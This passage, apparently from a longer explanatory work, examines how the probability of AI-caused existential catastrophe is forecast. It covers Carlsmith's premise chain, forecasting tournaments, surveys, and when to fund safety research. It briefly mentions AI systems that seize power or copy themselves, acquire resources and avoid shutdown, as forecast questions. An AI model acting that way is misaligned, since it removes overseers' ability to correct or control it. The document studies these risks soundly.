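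Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. He pointed out that he would have felt more confident if their numbers had been higher than his, so to be consistent he should feel less confident when they were lower.

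### Does survival need many things to go right?

Soares thought Carlsmith had put the wrong outcome at the end of the chain. He pointed out that guesses of about 50% per step multiply to 1.6% over six steps and 12.5% over three, and that Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had also written a version in which each premise is that something goes well, and it gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because humanity then survives if any one of six things goes right, so guesses of about 50% make survival look nearly certain.

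Soares proposed setting Carlsmith's argument beside one in which survival requires several conditions to hold together. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offered the figures to illustrate the form of the argument, not as his own estimates.

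Lifland made a similar point by comparison with board games, where good players think about how to win as well as how to avoid losing. The world is safe only if nobody deploys a system that seizes power. Lifland thought that readers who follow Carlsmith's steps tend to picture one system or one group of systems and forget how many developers there may be. His own estimates for the six steps gave a combined probability of 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

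Carlsmith replied to Lifland that the probability of reaching a good future is too broad a question, because it includes misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that safety requires a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland accepted that his approach would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

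In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some events do need many conditions. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny, and describing the event differently doesn't make it larger. A good argument should show as many separate conditions as the event has. If one hidden factor makes several steps succeed or fail together, that factor should become a premise. He also doubted that Soares's three conditions were all necessary, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a weaker research community if the technical problem was easy.

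This reply changes what the 22.5% means. If the three conditions together are enough for survival but people can sometimes survive without one of them, 22.5% is the minimum probability of survival. With a 40% chance of survival in all the other futures, the total would be 53.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is likewise a minimum for catastrophe. A person who accepted both sets of numbers would know only that the probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5%.

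Soares and Lifland are right that readers should try the argument in both directions, and Carlsmith said that doing so helped him. But the format explains only a small part of the difference between his estimate and Soares's. Soares estimated 77% with three premises and 69% with six, while Carlsmith estimated about 5% with either. To agree, they would still have to settle how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures.

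### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used a longer chain to reach a much more confident conclusion about a different event. It multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They entered the paper in a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views on AI. The judges' own probabilities for transformative AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

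By transformative AI they meant systems already deployed at scale that do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They thought brilliant but expensive systems could arrive much earlier, and that transformative AI was rather likely by 2100. They noted that cost hardly matters if a superintelligent system needs to carry out only one destructive act. So their 0.4% is not an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and they called AI a potential existential threat "worth worrying about today".

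| Condition | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | Not yet met |
| AI that learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Open |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Measurable only for tasks AI can already do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Measurable by price and reliability |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Measurable, but nobody knows how much is enough |
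| No derailment by regulation, AI itself, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% | Holding so far |

The step about running costs had the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated from the computing power of the brain that a human-level system would have cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. They calculated that costs would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands, and expected better hardware to cut them by a factor of at most 100 within 15 years. The rest of the reduction would have to come from systems that need much less computation than a brain. On learning, they argued that an AI cook who bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, can't do it much faster than a human cook. To speed up learning, developers would need to train many copies at once or build realistic simulations of nearly every job.

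They conceded that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said they had kept the conditions general enough to cover many routes and had estimated each one assuming the earlier ones were true. Assuming the earlier conditions raised some probabilities, because they expected a world close to transformative AI to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. It lowered others, because they thought such a world would also be more likely to pass strict laws or go to war.

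Christiano objected that the list includes events that would slow AI down but no matching ones that would speed it up, such as AI taking over AI research. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic makes this objection stronger than it was in 2023. But the estimate concerns software, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based much of their pessimism about costs on the physics of computer chips.

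None of the ten conditions can be settled before 2043 unless transformative AI arrives sooner, but some can already be partly tested. The condition on algorithms was still unmet in November 2026, judging by Hong's trial of new models on real tasks, but that is weak evidence about whether it will be met in the remaining 16 years. The condition on costs is hard to test because it covers nearly all tasks, and buyers can compare the price of AI with a worker's wage only for tasks that both can do.

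The conditions about derailment are the easiest to check. Developers were still releasing stronger models in late 2026, so no law, war, pandemic or depression had stopped them. The lack of a derailment so far has little effect on the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that no war, pandemic or depression would derail AI before 2043. If those risks were spread evenly over 20 years, three and a half years without a derailment would raise that chance to 65% and the final estimate from 0.40% to 0.44%. The true effect is probably smaller, because they expected the danger of war to grow as transformative AI came closer.

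Progress on software would matter more. If a reader became certain that developers would meet the conditions on algorithms, learning and running costs, but kept the other seven probabilities, their estimate would be just over 10%, at the bottom of the judges' range. The remaining disagreement would be about robots, chip factories and politics.

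## Whether forecasts about superintelligence can be checked

Carlsmith's reviewers read the same argument and gave overall probabilities that differ by a factor of about three million. In other fields, people settle such disagreements by looking at track records. If it rains on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, we have reason to trust the next forecast. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so forecasts about superintelligence need some other check.

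### Frequencies, theories and judgement

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

A car insurer starts from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. It might use all drivers in a city or only those of a certain age, and the choice might change the estimated risk by about 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference class,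 so the two cases differ in degree.

A theory can make up for missing cases if the system is simple enough. We have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but we have observed thousands of small ones, and scientists can extrapolate from them using a model of how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is estimates of how much computing a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the brain. Those guesses are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and they don't cover loss of control.

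That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter of them gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models behind it.

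Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on these forecasts, because they think a government has to justify restrictions to the people those restrictions burden. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions. Their argument therefore counts against a ban that rests on someone's 10% estimate of the risk, but hardly affects a foundation that spends its own money on alignment research. They also claimed that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that they can't know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

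Another reader asked how much human effort the forecasters assume. An astronomer can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in the ordinary course of building products. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% may mean that the danger is small or that it is large but people will work hard to avert it, and only the first would be a reason to do less.

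### Two forecasters who differ only on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot show who is right about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always states it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% for an event with a probability of 0.2%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F scores higher.

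The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so a forecast of 90% for an event that occurs scores −0.11 and a forecast of 1% scores −4.6. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the number is on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

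These figures assume that F and G forecast two different sets of events. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 points per question. Each forecaster's score also varies with luck on ordinary questions, such as when a 60% event doesn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32 points. Averaging over N questions reduces the standard deviation to 0.32/√N, and it takes roughly 160 million questions to make that as small as F's advantage.

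If F and G answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels, because they give identical answers to 99 questions out of 100. They differ only when the true probability p is below ε. If such an event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). Averaged over all questions, the difference between their scores has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4 as well. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the expected lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

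N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000

The same steps give 3 × 1.645² / ε², or about 81,000, for the Brier score. Both figures are rough. Of 108,000 events, about 1,080 have a probability below 1%, and only about five of those will happen, too few for the normal curve to describe well. Treating the rare events as a Poisson process, which suits small counts, raises the logarithmic figure to nearly 140,000. That is about a thousandth of what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but still too many to collect in practice. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, so about 800 tournaments of that size would be needed.

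But F and G agree on most of those 140,000 questions, so those questions don't help to distinguish them. A contest limited to events with probabilities below 1% would need only about 1,400. Large errors would take even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable". Their first difficulty remains, because the 300 events would be things like coups, eruptions and bank failures, and a good record on those may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

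They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to stay well above zero. A person torn equally between 0.01% and 10% does best by reporting the mean, about 5%. The mean is also the right probability to use when deciding whether to accept a bet, as it was for the patient whom an ambulance might take to either of two hospitals, so reporting it is not a bias.

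### Reasons to state a number anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 20%, without either noticing that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments to reject policies that would be compelling only if the risk were urgent and serious, and that advice depends on a rough estimate of the risk.

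Numerical forecasts also make changes of mind visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and magazines were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. On this view, forecasts should change with the evidence, so it is not a flaw that a tournament held today would produce different estimates of AI risk.

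These are good reasons to write a probability down, but they don't show that it is accurate. We know the Ukraine forecast was useful because the question resolved within three months. Forecasters can revise a probability of extinction by 2100 for decades without anyone learning whether the revisions made it more accurate.

### What a formal model would need

A mathematical model might help if observation cannot. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what such a model would have to contain. It starts from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's extreme version of the law is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this is true.

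They explain their method with a rocket. Alice has pointed hers straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model that tests Bob's objection can be wrong about many things, but it has to let the Moon move. Kovarik and colleagues applied the same reasoning to each step of an argument for extinction:

| Step in the argument | What a model must include |
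|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas like happiness are hard to define in physical terms | Human concerns that are not basic building blocks of the model; a game with one button for "help" and one for "harm" fails |
| A badly specified goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | Surroundings that the AI can alter or take apart |
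| Extreme disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their surroundings | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough system | At least one way round them, such as people to manipulate, the ability to make copies, restrictions that the AI can tamper with, or effects that the designers did not foresee |

Whoever builds the model must also have tried to represent the real world at least roughly. To prove anything with it, experts would need to work out the best strategy for each goal. They can do that for some kinds of poker, but not for the real world.

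Each of these requirements makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyse. The alternative is to run experiments, but these may require building the systems people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not the danger is real.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no theory is available, and suggests why one may be hard to find. But it is a conjecture, and Kovarik and colleagues did not prove that every adequate model must be intractable. They also allow that researchers could divide the question into parts and study each in a manageable model. For example, Bob can measure how fast the Moon moves without simulating the whole flight. Studying the parts would still leave open how likely each step is given the earlier ones,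 which is where applying the chain rule takes the most care.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast well in the short run hold a particular view of the long run. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in 2022, in a four-stage process that rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

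Four of the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the year an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

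| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But all four could be explained by language models improving faster than expected. Any one question favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

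The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000.

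Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. This is mildly encouraging for people who extrapolate AI test scores a few years ahead, but less helpful for forecasting catastrophe, where there is no trend to extend.

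The tournament was designed to test whether accurate forecasters view long-term risks differently from inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had much the same views about risks by 2100, with all correlations close to zero. So neither worried forecasters nor sceptics can dismiss the other side as bad forecasters. This may change as more questions resolve. The next group resolves in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

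### Twenty-two people look for a decisive question

If long-run forecasts can't be scored, people who disagree may still be able to name an earlier event that would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this over eight weeks in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

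Neither side persuaded the other. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. An existential catastrophe meant only extinction, or at least a million years with fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy, so a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines would not count.

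Participants then considered 33 short-run questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each one they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the risk if it happened. These are the medians for five of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: how likely | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried group: how likely | Worried group: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
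| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous unsolved mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

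Of the questions considered, answering the METR question would be expected to bring the two sides closest together. For one typical pair, who started 22.7 percentage points apart, a positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. When these outcomes are weighted by how likely the pair thought each was, the expected gap shrinks by about one point, or 5%. A negative finding would narrow the gap because several more years without such evidence would reassure the worried group. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%.

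Probability theory limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that raises the estimate above 1%, because that possibility alone would put the risk above 0.1%. The project's small numbers are therefore partly due to how far apart the groups began.

Each group was influenced most by people on its own side. The sceptics would raise their estimate if superforecasters did, but would not change it if alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary,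 one reader suggested that this difference may follow from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030, and some of the answers will do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups. By the participants' own estimates, an AI solution to one of the famous mathematical problems would leave the sceptics at 0.12% and the worried group at 20%. Annual US economic growth of 4%, another popular sign of powerful AI, would not change the median participant's view in either group.

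People may also not know what would change their minds. One question concerned two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. When the worried group had ten minutes to think, their median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37%. When they had an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than before the disasters. Perhaps some expected early accidents to prompt a strong response. Similarly, worried participants said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of the six who lowered theirs during the project did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. A chain of conditions needs conditional probabilities like these, and fifty more minutes of thought could change whether an event raised or lowered the estimate.

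### Surveys and older predictions

Surveys reach more people than tournaments, but the answers are very sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two milestones should be close together, yet the answers are 69 years apart.

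The questions about catastrophe show a similar effect. Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, although this is a special case of the first question. The forecasters in Istanbul likewise judged a diplomatic break more probable when given a cause for it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the researchers who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't, and that averaging the answers won't remove an error that most respondents share.

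Some older predictions of human-level AI can already be checked. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The predictions varied widely, but most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Many of those dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than amateurs, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error. People record and remember striking predictions more than dull ones, so the collection may exaggerate how overconfident researchers were.

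The old predictions of human-level AI were too early, and the 2022 forecasts of test scores were too late. These opposite errors suggest that the range of plausible dates should be wide. Shifting every date in one direction to correct for the more recent error would be a mistake.

### Links with a record and links without one

Forecasters have a track record on only one link in the chain, whether people will build superintelligent systems, and that record covers only the early stages. The 2022 forecasts give a reason to expect capable systems sooner than most people expected at the time, but they don't show how much further a system must go after it passes the tests. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity as good performance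 on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Nobody has yet scored forecasts about whether a system's goals will go wrong. This could change, because the METR question and others like it describe behaviour that researchers can look for. A positive result would show that a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but one sceptic pointed out that it wouldn't show that the system would do so or harm anyone.

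Forecasts about whether people will correct dangerous systems are harder to check. Forecasters could predict whether companies will withdraw a dangerous system or whether governments will pass a particular law, and then learn from the results. But these cases would involve systems that people can still switch off. Frequent success in correcting them would be reassuring only if more capable systems failed in similar ways, which is disputed. Nobody will be able to score a forecast about the last link, from lost control to extinction, in time to use the result.

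Most of the disagreement is about these later links. The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by that figure gives a rough probability of catastrophe this century if such AI arrives, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Over a thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a severe fall in population or well-being, their estimates were 30% and 40%. Many of the sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone by 2100, and a forecaster's record of predicting test scores is no evidence of whether they are right.

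## When uncertainty is a reason to start research early

Sceptics and worried participants still disagreed widely after the 2023 project, so anyone deciding now whether to fund research must do so without an agreed probability. The decision also depends on how much the research would help, which is even harder to estimate for superintelligence.

### The expected-value condition

By the same rule as the town's levee, research is worth its cost if:

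p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability of the problem if nobody does the research, r is the share of that probability the research removes, L is the loss if the problem happens, and c is what the research costs. If p is 1% and r is 10%, the research lowers the probability from 1% to 0.9%.

Take a deliberately cautious case. A funder puts p at 0.1%, slightly below the median sceptic's estimate in the 2023 project. The funder counts only $1 trillion of damage, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and is considering a research programme that costs $20 million. The expected loss, p × L, is then $1 billion, and everything depends on r:

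| Share of the risk removed (r) | Expected loss avoided | Return on each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $5 |
| 2% | $20 million | $1 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | 5 cents |
| 0% | nothing | nothing |

To estimate r, the funder has to consider another chain of conditions. The researchers must find something useful, nobody else would have found it in time, developers must adopt it, and it must work. If the first three have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, and the method removes half the danger, r is 1% and the programme loses money. If all four figures are raised by half, r is about 5% and the programme returns two and a half times its cost. Defenders of early research therefore have to rely on the same kind of long chain that they distrust when critics use it to argue that catastrophe is improbable.

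The second link in that chain is easy to forget. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stressed that the value of research is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened anyway. He also proposed a rough way to estimate the chance of success when nobody can guess a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten. If the problem could take anything from x to y units of work, and every order of magnitude in between is equally plausible, then:

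Chance of success after z units = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem could take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in effort within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of solving it. Ten extra researcher-years add about 1 point if other people will do 100 before the deadline, but only about 0.01 points if they will do 10,000. On this model, an extra researcher helps most with a problem that few others will work on before the deadline.

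Some problems are impossible, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged, and the formula ignores this. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid. If Yampolskiy is right that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible, research on achieving it has an r of zero, although proving it impossible could still be very valuable.

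### Large losses and low thresholds

Dividing both sides of the condition by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the research is worth paying for:

p > c / (r × L)

A larger loss lowers this threshold. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) responded to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and that scientists and journalists often forget this. Roache had made a similar point against Nordmann.

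Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100. Since AI might endanger eight billion people, Price thought we should demand far more safety than NASA did. He suggested the accident rate of commercial airlines, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

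That figure is a poor standard. Airlines know their accident rate because they make about 100,000 flights a day, but nobody could show that a superintelligent system has less than a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. The principle is more useful as a reason to investigate. Even then, the threshold depends on r as much as on L. A loss 1,000 times larger lowers the threshold by a factor of 1,000 only if research is just as likely to help. If research is also 1,000 times less likely to help, the threshold stays the same.

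Price also argued that anyone who wants to dismiss an extinction risk needs a very strong case, because wrongly dismissing one is worse than wrongly studying one. Similarly, emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one can be fatal, and courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. The argument is convincing for research but less so for a ban, which would do far more harm if the risk turned out not to be real.

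### Paying to find out

Research can also be worthwhile because it shows how large the danger is. The value of information is the most someone should pay for an answer before knowing what it will be.

Suppose a government could spend $30 billion on a safety policy that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss. It thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, so the policy would avoid an expected loss of about $25 billion, which is less than it costs. Now suppose a study could reveal which figure is right. If the risk is 0.1%, the government would skip the policy. If it is 10%, the government would spend $30 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 billion, for an expected net gain of $20 billion. The 10% figure has a 50% chance of being right, so the study is worth $10 billion. Even a study with only a 1% chance of settling the question is worth $100 million.

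Information has no value in this sense if it can't change the decision. The median sceptic in the 2023 project would have raised their estimate only to 1% if METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. At 1%, the policy would avoid an expected loss of just $5 billion, so the sceptic would still reject it. The same evaluation is worth a great deal to someone undecided between 0.1% and 10%.

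### Lead time and the time left

Delaying research is dangerous when the research and its adoption may take longer than the time left before superintelligence arrives. Cryptographers make the same comparison when they decide how soon to replace codes that a future quantum computer could break.

If researchers knew that a dangerous system would arrive in 22 years and that the lead time was 15 years, they could safely wait five years. Suppose instead that both numbers are uncertain but have the same averages. The system arrives in 7, 22 or 37 years, and the lead time is 5, 15 or 25 years, with all nine combinations equally likely.

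| When research starts | Both numbers known | Both numbers uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Now | In time | In time in 6 cases out of 9 |
| In 5 years | In time | In time in 5 cases out of 9 |
| In 10 years | Too late | In time in 4 cases out of 9 |

A five-year delay causes no failures when the numbers are known, but it causes failure in one case in nine when they are uncertain. In the bottom row, uncertainty has the opposite effect, leaving some chance of success where the best guesses leave none. Uncertainty about dates and difficulty therefore makes delay riskier mainly when our best guesses leave time to spare.

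In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median forecast of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after he wrote. By transformative AI he roughly meant AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of technological progress. He argued that governments can't wait for this uncertainty to shrink, because it probably won't until the systems are almost here, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He compared a minister who picks a comfortable date from the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't.

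Ord also described how the debate about starting early has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years and argued for starting at once because preparation could take that long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years and called the work premature. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, so the earlier argument for starting at once applies to their forecasts too.

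Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive also supports some slow projects. Ord thinks a book on AI risk takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. That chance lowers the expected value of writing the book by only about a fifth. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a conversation recorded in July 2026, he warned against choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Researchers who prepare only for the earliest dates could neglect projects that would help much more if AI arrived late.

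### Why some work should wait

Work done early may turn out to be useless. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another danger was worse, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The further away a threat is, the less we know about its form and how to prevent it. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it could make specific research done in 2014 worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

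Other kinds of work are worth more if they happen early. Correcting a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people can use it for the rest of their careers. Ord thought that one early hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also considered research with many stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding more people at the end of such research can't make up for the missing years, but he was unsure how much this mattered, because examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

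Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on finding the right direction and building up the field, and postponing most research on specific dangers. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was credible or attract other scientists to work on it. At the time, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040, and the most prominent researchers among them by 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away. That decade has passed, and Ord's own median estimate for transformative AI is only 12 years away, so his argument for postponing research on specific dangers is now much weaker.

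Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used a model to compare safety work that assumes AI will arrive within 20 years with work that assumes it will arrive 20 to 70 years from now. Most people thought the later dates more likely. But only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, and each extra unit of work adds less when others have already done a lot. The model combines three ratios:

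Value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (probability of soon / probability of later) × (usefulness of today's work for soon / for later) × (total work for later / total work for soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so work that assumed an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work that assumed a late one, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. A second model assumed that work done today keeps attracting more work in the future. It replaces the last two ratios with the amount of past work on a late arrival divided by the amount on an early one. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, so the product is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work on a late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on an early one.

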